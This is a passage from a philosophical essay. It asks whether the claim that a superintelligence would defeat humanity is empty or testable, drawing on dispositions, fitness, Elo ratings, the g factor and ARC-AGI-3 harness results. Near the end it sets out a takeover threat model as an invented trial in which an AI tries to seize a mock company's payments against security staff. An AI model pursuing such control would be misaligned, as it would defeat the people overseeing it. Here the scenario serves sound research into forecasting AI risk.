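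Critics disagree about what is wrong with the candidate's answer, as Elanor Taylor shows in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*. Some say it is circular. If having a dormitive virtue just means reliably causing sleep, the candidate has only repeated the question. Similarly, John Locke complained that explaining digestion by a digestive faculty tells us only that something able to digest does the digesting. The candidate could insist that the virtue is a separate thing inside the opium, but nobody has observed it except through the sleep it produces. Other critics object that he leaves out the mechanism. Opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble substances the body makes and bind to opiate receptors in the brain.

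Taylor doesn't think it is obviously worthless to answer that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. The answer places the cause in the opium rather than in the sleepers or their surroundings, so it at least tells us where to look. It also sounds better in a comparison, such as "Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because Laura took opium, which has a dormitive virtue". For Taylor, whether the answer explains anything depends partly on whether the sleep depends on some power in the opium, and partly on what the questioner wants to know, which for doctors is usually a mechanism.

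A statement can help us predict something without explaining it. Saying that opium has a "dormitive virtue", or a power to cause sleep, doesn't explain why it makes people sleepy, but someone who had never heard of opium could use this to predict that taking it before driving would be dangerous.

Philosophers call properties like this dispositions. We describe dispositions such as fragility and solubility by saying what a thing would do in certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an object doesn't have to actually do anything to have a disposition. A glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile, so "fragile" can't be just a summary of past breakages.

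*Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties*, a chapter of the book *The Material Mind*, treats intelligence as a disposition. It takes "Mary is intelligent" to mean something like a series of conditional statements, such as "if someone gave Mary a complex mathematical problem, she would solve it easily." The chapter then distinguishes general statements about dispositions from particular ones. "Fragile things generally break when they fall" is true because of what "fragile" means, but "this glass broke because it was fragile" could be false, because the glass might have broken by landing on a mine. A fragile glass also doesn't have to break when it falls, since the floor might be on springs. Similarly, if caffeine counteracts opium, someone who takes both may stay awake, although the opium still has the same power to cause sleep.

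By the same reasoning, "Intelligent agents generally achieve their goals" may be true by definition, while "This machine will achieve this goal" is not.

The word "generally" could make the claim a tautology again. If we say that a fragile glass breaks in ordinary circumstances, but call the circumstances extraordinary whenever it doesn't break, we are only saying that it will break unless it doesn't. The chapter answers that anyone who blames interference must be able to detect it independently. A falling body should drop gt²/2 metres in t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It drops less in air, but we can measure air friction separately, so we can keep the law. The phlogiston theory held that burning things lose mass because they give off phlogiston. When the residue turned out to be heavier, defenders could save the theory by giving phlogiston a negative mass, but they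 had no other evidence for that.

Suppose a machine loses a conflict with humanity, and its defenders say it was intelligent enough to win but somebody cut off its electricity. We can check whether somebody did, so this is a legitimate excuse, and they can still call the machine intelligent. But the victory premise was that people wouldn't be able to stop it, so they have to give up the claim that its ability would be enough to win.

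### Survival of the fittest

Critics of evolutionary theory have made a similar charge. If we identify the fittest organisms by counting their offspring, "survival of the fittest" seems to mean only that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring.

In 1979 Susan Mills and John Beatty answered that fitness is a propensity, or probabilistic disposition, to leave offspring, and not the number an organism actually leaves. Suppose lightning kills one of two genetically identical squirrels before it can breed, and the other raises six young. If fitness is a count of offspring, the survivor was much fitter. On Mills and Beatty's view, the two squirrels were equally fit and one was unlucky. Because this view separates fitness from the actual number of offspring, a difference in fitness can help to explain a difference in offspring. They measured an organism's fitness by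 its expected number of offspring, which is the average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities. For example, an organism that is equally likely to leave none or four has an expected number of two.

One objection is that the slogan still looks either tautological or untestable. "Organisms with a greater propensity to leave offspring will probably leave more" seems to follow from what "propensity" means. And if the fitter organisms leave fewer offspring, a defender can always blame bad luck, as with the squirrel.

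The objection is right about the slogan, but biologists also make claims that could be false, for example that dark moths are fitter than pale ones in a sooty wood because birds find them less easily. We could test this by putting both kinds on tree trunks and counting how many the birds eat, before any moth has laid an egg. Bad luck also becomes a less plausible excuse as the numbers grow. A lightning strike can explain what happened to one squirrel, but chance can't explain why thousands of dark moths leave fewer offspring than pale ones in one sooty wood after another.

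In *Probability in Biology*, Millstein defends a fuller version of the propensity view, in which fitness is a "probabilistic ability, based on heritable physical traits". We can therefore examine an organism's traits as well as its offspring. Millstein also ties the ability to particular environments and populations and to a specified number of generations, so whether an organism is fit depends partly on its surroundings.

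The number of generations matters because expected offspring can be misleading, and Mills and Beatty later raised problems for their own measure. Suppose one plant always leaves two offspring, while another leaves five in good years and none in bad years, which are equally common. The second plant has the higher expected number, 2.5, but its line dies out in the first bad year. Which plant is fitter depends on how many generations we consider, much as the ranking of two agents depends on how we weight their environments.

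Mills and Beatty weren't writing about intelligence, but their answer also works well for the goal-achievement definition. Legg and Hutter's formula already uses expected reward, so their score measures a propensity, and an intelligent agent can be unlucky. This is why they could call "Yes" the intelligent answer in the game with the ten-dollar notes, although it gets the player shot. The objection also applies, because "Intelligent agents tend to achieve their goals" is still uninformative. To learn something, we need a claim about a particular agent, based on evidence other than the success we are trying to predict.

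### Kasparov and Mr. G

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what he expects to observe if he believes that Garry Kasparov is a highly intelligent chess player. He doesn't know what moves Kasparov will make. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", and says his own chess is so weak that, in any position, his best guess at the next move would be the same whichever of them was playing.

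His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because it predicts that the game will end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. He has no idea which of the vast number of such positions will occur, but a vast number of others, the draws and losses, would prove him wrong. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he gives to a win.

In his second example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive, and he would predict the same if the friend lived in another part of the city. He doesn't need to know where they start, whereas predicting a planet's position normally requires knowing where it is now. His prediction depends on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. He describes this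 last condition as a relation between the friend and the city, so it isn't a property of the friend alone.

A commenter under *Belief in Intelligence* objected that we can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom of the machine without being able to easily calculate its path, and nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Another commenter replied that gravity never makes water climb a small rise to reach a long drop beyond it. If we block the hole, the ball stops somewhere else, whereas a driver who finds a road closed will try another road.

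Yudkowsky uses a similar test in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Describing a system by its goals is useful when we can disturb it in ways that ruin our predictions of the intermediate steps but not of the outcome. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to come up heads adds nothing.

Another commenter found none of this remarkable. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. That depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the heating comes on whenever the room gets too cold. Similarly, we hardly know how Kasparov wins, but we know from his record that he can beat ordinary masters, so we can predict that he will.

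I think the commenter is right and that this strengthens the reply to the charge of tautology. We can predict success from ability without a theory of intelligence if we have a record of past results and a reason to think the same ability still applies.

### A forecast from ratings

Chess players have turned such records into numbers. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player's rating rises after better results than the system expected and falls after worse ones. If a player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

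E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

Suppose Kasparov has a rating of 2850 and Mr. G has a rating of 2600, so d is 250. Then 10^(−250/400) is about 0.237, and Kasparov's expected score is 1/1.237, or about 0.81. Over 100 games he should collect about 81 points, which he could do without winning 81 games, for example with 70 wins, 22 draws and 8 losses.

The formula can forecast a game between Kasparov and Mr. G even if they have never played each other. Suppose each has played many games against grandmasters rated 2700, and that Kasparov averaged 0.70 and Mr. G 0.36. Those averages correspond to ratings of 2850 and 2600, for which the formula forecasts a score of 0.81 for Kasparov against Mr. G. This forecast goes beyond both sets of results, because it assumes that a single number can represent a player's strength against everyone, which it couldn't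 for the two players of rock-paper-scissors. The forecast could be wrong if, for example, Kasparov finds Mr. G's style unusually awkward.

A few games wouldn't be enough to test the forecast. If we ignore draws, Kasparov would score 5 or less out of 10 about one time in forty even if the ratings were exactly right. But if he scored about 50 out of 100, chance would not be a believable explanation, and the forecast would be wrong. The system would then lower his rating and raise Mr. G's until they fitted the new results, but this wouldn't make the old forecast correct.

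Organisers also calculate a performance rating, which is roughly the rating that would match a player's results in a single tournament. "She won because her performance rating was 2850" is as empty as the candidate's answer about opium, because organisers calculated the 2850 from her results. But if we use the same number to forecast her next tournament, the forecast could be badly wrong.

The word "superintelligence" can be used in the same two ways. Calling a machine superintelligent can help us forecast whether it would defeat humanity if we judge its ability beforehand, from other evidence, but it explains nothing if we use the word only because the machine has already won.

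### Whether any behaviour counts as success

In chess, we know from the rules what a player is trying to do. Elsewhere we often have to infer the goal from the behaviour, and Robin Hanson raised a difficulty with this in a comment under *Optimization*. Unless we limit the preferences we consider, we can explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences. For example, a man who loses his savings at roulette has succeeded if his goal was to be poor. If we can always choose the goal afterwards, no agent ever fails, and "able agents succeed" is empty again. Hanson added that this doesn't seem to be much of a problem in practice.

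Yudkowsky replied that we should attribute preferences to a system only if our beliefs about those preferences let us predict something in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. We use some of the evidence to infer what the system wants and some to infer how capable it is. Together, the two conclusions must predict enough of the remaining evidence to make up for the evidence we used to reach them.

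He also states the test in terms of message length. Knowing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should let us describe later events more briefly. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a jumbled string of heads and tails. The theory that a mind wanted exactly that string fails the test because it makes the message longer. Reporting the flips takes 30 bits, while naming the string the mind wanted also takes 30 bits, plus a few more to say that there is a mind. The theory also predicts badly. If the mind still wants the same string, the next 30 flips should repeat it, which a fair coin would do about once in a billion attempts.

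The chess players pass the test. Suppose we have to report the results of 100 games between Kasparov and Mr. G, again without draws. If the reader knows nothing about the players, each result takes one bit, or 100 bits in all. If we first explain that Kasparov wants to win and does so 81% of the time, an efficient code takes about 0.7 bits per game, or 70 bits. Even if the explanation takes 10 bits, we save 20. If he won only half of his games, the explanation wouldn't shorten the report of the results, and we would have wasted the 10 bits.

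The test also applies to the gambler. If he wanted to be poor, he would be willing to give his money away and would be sorry when he won. If he borrows from his brother to keep playing and buys everyone a drink when he wins, the theory that he wanted to be poor makes the wrong predictions.

A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* shows that even an impressive result can be evidence against a claim of ability. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the situation would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome that scores only 10 bits is then evidence that no optimizer was there, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts. Likewise, if someone claims that a machine is vastly better than people at a task and it turns out to be slightly better, we should be less confident in the claim.

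So the reply answers Hanson's objection as far as prediction goes, but it doesn't show that we have found the system's real goal. A player who wants to win and chooses the best moves behaves exactly like one who wants to lose and always picks the worst move for that purpose. The second description is perverse but hardly longer, since it only reverses both the goal and the method. More plausibly, a chess program might be trying to give checkmate or to please the person who runs it. As long as that person wants it to win, we can't tell which by watching it play.

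The difference doesn't matter for forecasting the next game, but it would matter if the operator played against the program and hoped to win. Yudkowsky assumes here that preferences usually stay the same for longer than we have been watching. That is reasonable for chess champions, but even a stable goal can look like a different one until circumstances change.

### How far the forecast reaches

A rating predicts results in the kind of contest that produced it. Kasparov's 2850 doesn't predict how he would do in a boxing match, and it isn't fully reliable even for other forms of chess. The international chess federation keeps separate ratings for slow, rapid and blitz games because some players are much better at one than another.

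Other dispositions have the same limit. According to *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties*, a bouncing ball becomes brittle at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Watching it bounce a thousand times in a warm room would give excellent evidence about its next bounce in that room, but none about what it would do in the cold. A thermostat that has held a house at 20°C for ten mild winters may fail in a severe one if the boiler is too small. We can rely on Yudkowsky's friend to reach the airport because he knows the city, but we would be less confident in a city he had never visited.

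A machine that has outscored programmers on a thousand tasks will probably outscore them on the next task of the same sort. Calling the machine "able" doesn't make this prediction true by definition, since it could still turn out wrong. But we have no past conflicts between such machines and humanity from which to estimate a machine's chance of winning one, and we couldn't rely on repeated conflicts to correct a mistaken forecast, because humanity might lose the first.

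Predictions can rest on knowledge of how something works as well as on past records. A chemist who knows that morphine works by binding to opiate receptors can predict that a drug blocking those receptors will stop opium from causing sleep, even if nobody has tried the combination. Someone who knows only that opium has made people sleep can't predict this. To predict from a machine's programming record how it would fare in a conflict, we would need comparable knowledge of how its abilities work and what could block them, or evidence that success at one kind of task carries over to others.

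## Whether ability carries over between domains

Legg and Hutter's definition requires success "in a wide range of environments", and people usually call an agent that meets it generally intelligent. "General" can summarize past results, as when we call a swimmer an all-rounder because she has won races in every stroke. It can also express a prediction that an agent that has succeeded in many domains will succeed in others. The argument for AI risk relies on the prediction, because we have no results from a conflict between a machine and humanity.

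The prediction that ability carries over between domains could be false. Suppose a company trains a system for forty tests, from tax law to protein chemistry, and it gets the best score in the world on all of them. It then does worse than a beginner at drawing up a railway timetable, which the company never trained it to do. Its average over the forty-one tasks is still far higher than anyone else's, but anyone who inferred from the forty tests that it could draw up a timetable was wrong. If we insist that a truly general intelligence would have managed the timetable, we can't call any system general until we have tried it on everything that matters.

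The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems, measure skill and not intelligence. He thought that with enough training data, developers could give a system skill at a task without giving it any general ability to reason. If he is right, the company has trained its system in forty separate skills, and we have no reason to expect a forty-first without training for it.

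### An umbrella word

Robin Hanson raised a similar doubt in 2011. He imagined somebody discovering a grand theory of "betterness", using it to improve his health, his wealth and the theory itself, and ending up ruling the world. The story is silly because "better" is an umbrella word for whatever we happen to like about hair, jokes and armies, which have no single thing in common for a theory to describe. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" is an umbrella word too, for mental abilities. He told a commenter that theories of betterness can exist but are unlikely to add great power, and that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be pretty much the same.

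The commenter thought the comparison ridiculous because nobody supposes that one mechanism produces a better cup of tea, a better car and a better girlfriend, whereas one mechanism could well produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour. Improving that mechanism would improve them all. This is a fair reply to the claim that a common mechanism makes no sense, but it doesn't show that one exists. Another commenter described how a brain running on a computer might improve by trial and error, with a new memory module for each task. That would produce broad ability without a common mechanism or a general theory, because somebody would have added each part separately.

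Even with a word as broad as "better", the good qualities it covers often go together. A rich town tends to have better roads, schools and restaurants than a poor one, so a visitor who sees smooth roads can reasonably expect good schools. But resurfacing the roads wouldn't improve the schools, because the town paid for each separately. Similarly, we can observe that abilities go together and use one to predict another without having found anything that produces them all.

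### Specialists and generalists

Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, asked in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) whether general ability might be much harder to build than people assumed. Researchers had expected it since the 1950s, but had instead built separate programs that played chess, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* or drove cars, and could do little else. This part of his case is weaker now, because a single language model can write programs, answer legal questions and prove theorems. He also suggested that a generalist might perform far worse than a specialist, which doesn't depend on the state of AI in 2014.

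He illustrated it with a toy model in which a mind has three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. Suppose that minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so anyone who wants the most power for the effort should build the third mind, which has the most uneven scores.

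The obvious way around this is to combine two specialists. If (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) combined perfectly, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. Armstrong supposes instead that they interfere with each other and produce (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than the 2,500 each specialist had alone. He invented these numbers to show what a world without general intelligence could look like, and he remained convinced that general intelligence was possible and deserved the most worry. But he concluded that the most dangerous AI might have minimal general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one area.

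One reader said that a machine could be dangerous without being good at everything, for example if it were good at designing viruses. Armstrong answered that a narrow machine has only one method and fails if people defeat that method, whereas a general machine can look for others. Generality therefore matters to the victory premise mainly because people can block one method more easily than many.

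### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They deny that this gives a single scale for ranking minds. In the usual picture, which they call the linear model, AI progresses along such a scale from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence.

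One of their reasons is that any such scale, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on how we weight different tasks. They add that humans aren't a neutral standard. We can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and our plans would fail almost immediately in the deep sea.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman and subhuman performance in patterns we don't expect. Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, identify objects under a huge range of conditions, yet researchers can make them mislabel a picture by altering it in ways nobody can see. Some critics conclude that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that we don't treat optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They also cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which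 found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people don't notice.

They warn sceptics against inferring from one absurd mistake that a system lacks general ability, and enthusiasts against inferring from an IQ test that it has any. The warning about IQ tests is sound, since language models already score above the human average on some of them and few people take this as strong evidence of general ability.

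But having many dimensions doesn't by itself stop us from predicting one from another. Height and weight are different dimensions, but knowing someone's height still helps us guess their weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this principle, since they say that a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". We can only find out how weak those correlations are by measuring them.

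### Evidence from human minds

The usual argument that ability carries over between domains is based on human evolution. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are about three times as large. Evolution shaped our ancestors to find food, make simple tools and deal with one another. Yet people now do chemical engineering, write software and fly to the Moon, none of which chimpanzees can do even badly. Whatever changed during human evolution seems to have improved performance in domains our ancestors never encountered.

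In a comment on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai asked how else one could explain why humans succeed in hundreds of fields for which evolution never produced a specialist. Armstrong answered that a minimum of understanding and planning may go a long way, and that human society took a long time to reach its present power by building on what earlier generations had learned. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of modern people with their distant ancestors supports him, since their brains were similar but their powers were very different. So the comparison with chimpanzees shows that brains, language and accumulated culture together carried over to new domains, but not how much the brains contributed.

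We also chose the list of domains. Armstrong notes that humans do well at problems that come in formats suited to human learning, and chemical engineering is a discipline that humans invented and wrote textbooks for. He adds that we would be hopeless at predicting the behavior of a complicated computer program picked at random. Wei Dai replies that nothing with limited computing power could do that, which seems right. His point resembles the lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems that no method does well on every problem.

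Mental tests provide more precise evidence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability, *g*, was responsible. Later researchers have found positive correlations across many sets of tests and many populations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Independently built sets of tests also rank people in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.95.

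To say that one factor explains half of the variation means roughly this. We put all the tests on a common scale and give each person one number, chosen so that it reproduces as much as possible of the differences between people on all the tests. If the best such number reproduces half of them, the factor explains 50%. When *k* tests all correlate with one another at the same level *r*, the share is

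(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

A single number can account for 20% of the variation in scores on five unrelated tests, because it can match one of them. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the share is 60% for five tests and 51% for forty, so we need to know how many tests each share is based on before comparing them.

Finding one factor that explains a large share of the variation in test scores doesn't prove that people have a single general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many small abilities can produce the same pattern. Suppose a mind has 100 unrelated small abilities and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, and a general factor will appear even though the mind has no general ability. Krakauer separates the statistical *g*, which is a pattern in scores, from the psychological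 *g*, which would be its cause.

Someone who scores well on nine tests will probably do well on a tenth that draws on the same abilities, whether the reason is one general ability or many small overlapping ones. The reason therefore hardly matters for a forecast about people. But Armstrong remarked that the correlation between people's abilities "need not exist for AIs", whose abilities may come from different parts put together in a different way.

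### One factor in benchmark scores

AI systems, too, tend to score well on many benchmarks if they score well on one. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, analyses the scores behind the organisation's index of AI capabilities, which combines 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI kept the benchmarks created since 2023 and the models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from similar models. The largest factor captured about half of the variation in scores, and its weights were positive for every benchmark. The second was only borderline distinguishable from chance. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks from the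 same category.

Other analyses attributed a larger share of the variation to one factor. Ilić and Gignac, in an earlier study that Krakauer describes, found a share of about 66% across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) the share is almost 70%, although up to three factors explain more variation than random data would produce. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 had results on all five of his core tests, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor explained 90% of the variation among those 19 models.

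| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Drawn from 39 | About half |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |

These shares are at least as large as the human one, but they don't show that AI systems have more general intelligence than people do, because the 19 models aren't a random sample. They include successive versions from the same few companies, and later versions are better at nearly everything. Psychologists would also find a very large general factor if they tested a mixed group of toddlers and adults. Epoch AI makes this point about benchmarks whose results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, since almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

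Krakauer therefore estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose with release date, removed that trend, and analysed what was left. The share fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains only part of the pattern.

The share may also be shrinking. On a set of four tests, one factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024, when developers began to sell models that reason at length before answering. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer says, but a decline wouldn't be surprising. In a discussion of a "sports quotient", a reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that a person who weighs 150 pounds will beat one who weighs 500 at tennis, sprinting and soccer. Among Olympic athletes, who are all very fit, body types differ widely from sport to sport. Similarly,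 when every model is good, the remaining differences may be mostly in specialisation.

Researchers also disagree about the number of factors, having found one, two or three in different studies. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, this is mostly because the set of AI systems keeps changing and the benchmarks cover too little of what a mind could do. The narrow coverage is the more serious problem for forecasts about new domains, because a factor that fits every existing benchmark may not fit a kind of task that no benchmark covers.

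### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which models would get nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them together because customers want them all and developers work on each.

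Models' scores can rise together across domains even when ability doesn't carry over from one domain to another. Suppose three developers train models for law, chess and programming, and training for one never helps with another. The smallest developer can afford enough training to score 10 points in each domain, the next 20 and the largest 30. A single factor, the developer's budget, then explains all the variation in the scores. All three models would score zero on a fourth test that nobody had trained for, because none of their training carries over.

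Removing the trend over time wouldn't reveal this, because developers with different budgets release models in the same month. Shared training data would have a similar effect. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so a larger model that absorbs more of the text will know more law, chess and programming at once. Krakauer lists shared data as an alternative explanation to a shared mechanism, and adds that laboratories work to raise their scores on known benchmarks, which makes those scores rise together.

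Epoch AI found what it calls weak evidence for the contingent world in its own data. Its second factor gave high scores to models that were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised these as Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and if a single ability determined performance on every task, that work should have made its models good at advanced mathematics too. Epoch AI thinks that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though developers might spend this money even if training on one task helped greatly with others.

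An unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what developers have trained their models on. A controlled experiment avoids this problem. *Continual-ARC* (2026) used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. A library of 160 basic functions generates the rules of 400 of these puzzles, so a solver that learned the functions on some puzzles could apply them to others. Systems built around the language model Qwen worked through a stream of puzzles and then attempted 100 they hadn't seen.

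Some of the systems left the model unchanged and let it store programs and notes as it went, but none of these did measurably better on the unseen puzzles. In one version, a stronger model wrote all the programs and notes and solved 98% of the puzzles in the stream, but Qwen couldn't make use of them. After being trained on the stronger model's guidance, Qwen solved 47 to 52 of the unseen puzzles, compared with 18 for the untrained model in the same set-up. Untrained Qwen solved 31 without the set-up, so part of the gain came from learning to operate it, but the rest was ability that had carried over.

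So ability can carry over in AI systems, at least between puzzles made of the same parts, and the same experience may make ability carry over in one system and not in another. This is only weak evidence about whether ability carries over between tasks as different as programming and politics.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that ability may not carry over even between two versions of one task. They adapted a test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. The 11 human participants did well with pictures or text, and almost perfectly once they could see a record of their moves. Several models scored near zero on the harder picture version even with the full record. When the researchers added a text description that contained no new information, GPT-5's score in one comparison rose from 0.631 to 0.989. We would confidently expect a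 person who can solve such a puzzle from a description to solve it from a picture, but that expectation would have been wrong for these models.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tries to test directly whether ability carries over. It puts an agent into small turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people with no preparation had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%. The scoring heavily penalizes trial and error. If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and an AI needs 100, the AI's score is the square of 10/100, or 1%.

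A test with Duke University produced something close to the imaginary system with forty top scores. Claude Opus 4.6 ran inside a harness, the software that shows a model the game, controls what it can remember and carries out its moves. With a harness hand-built for one particular game, it scored 97.1%. In a game it hadn't seen before, it scored 0%. Much of the skill evidently came from the people who wrote the harness, and it didn't carry over to the new game.

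A harness can also hide ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work the game out again from a bare record of its actions. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise long histories, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

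Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted settings of this kind. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but rules out harnesses that someone made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. This distinction is sensible because a harness hand-made for one game brings in human knowledge of that game, whereas a memory helps in any game.

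ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a wider gap for that model. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which lets every company's model carry forward notes it chooses. On the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, it scored 99.9% and cost about $7,000 less. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, far more than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

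For Legg and Hutter, an agent is a rule for choosing actions. A model that loses its earlier reasoning and a model that keeps it will act differently after the same history, so they are two agents, with separate scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. We can't say how able Astra is until we specify which agent we mean. ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

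Confusing gains from a model with gains from its harness produces bad forecasts. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. That is still an enormous improvement, but anyone extrapolating from the mismatched scores would credit the new model with progress that came from the harness.

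Astra's results are evidence that ability carries over further than it did for Opus 4.6 in the Duke test. On the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, in games whose rules it had to discover. ARC Prize sees this as meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and developers can study 25 public examples before their models play the hidden ones.

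ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run its own code. It built a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrol movements. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together. A model that can write its own tools can gain abilities after a test, so its score in a harness without such tools doesn't set an upper limit on what it could do elsewhere.

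## Versions of the claim that could prove false

GPT-6 Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores because it was tested with two kinds of memory, so even a claim about a puzzle game must specify what the machine has to work with. "A superintelligence would get what it wants" doesn't specify what the machine has to work with, how we would recognise a superintelligence, what it wants, or who is trying to stop it. If we specify these things before any contest takes place, we get a claim that could turn out to be false.

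### Restating the claim

The repair takes five steps:

1. Measure the machine's ability without using the outcome in question. If the claim is about winning conflicts, the tests can cover programming, planning and reading accounts, but not winning conflicts.
2. Name the outcome precisely enough that both sides will agree on whether it happened. "Gains influence" is too vague.
3. Name the opposition, including how many people there are, how skilled they are, what they know and what they are allowed to do.
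4. Fix the resources on both sides, such as money, time, computing and access.
5. Say in advance what result would count against the claim.

Nobody can stage a trial war between a machine and humanity, but people can stage smaller contests. Here is a claim about one, with invented details:

One version of the claim is that a highly capable AI system will take control of a mock company's payments within 30 days in at least 80% of attempts. To qualify, the system must outscore 99% of professional programmers, accountants and negotiators on tests that both sides accept beforehand. It starts with $10,000, an email account, a fixed amount of computing and no passwords. Fifty paid professionals play the company's staff, including five security specialists who know that an intruder may be at work and can disconnect any machine. The claim is false if the system succeeds in 12 or fewer of 20 attempts.

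A system could pass all the tests and still fail to get near the payments, because none of the tests involves breaking into a company. The last sentence allows for bad luck. A system with a true success rate of 80% would succeed 14 times or fewer in about 20% of series, so 14 successes wouldn't refute the claim. Such a system would succeed 12 times or fewer in only about 3% of series.

Twenty successes would support the claim about this company, but humanity is a much larger opponent. Researchers could repeat the exercise with 500 staff and then 5,000, see how quickly the success rate fell, and extrapolate to humanity. That prediction might still be wrong, because a whole society can do things no company can, such as passing laws or cutting the power to a data centre.

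### The quantity in dispute

The exercise could also measure the returns to intelligence. Researchers would run several systems of different ability with the same money, time and computing, and see how much more often the abler ones succeeded. The results might look like either column of this invented table:

| Score on the ability tests | Success rate if returns are high | Success rate if returns are low |
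|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 120 | 35% | 14% |
| 140 | 70% | 16% |
| 160 | 92% | 17% |

The machines are equally intelligent in both columns, so we can't use the definition of intelligence to decide which column is right. Researchers could also handicap the more able system until it won only half the time. In the earlier formula, where strength is ability raised to the power *a* and multiplied by resources, a system with twice its rival's ability can match it with a quarter of the resources if *a* is 2, and with an eighth if *a* is 3.

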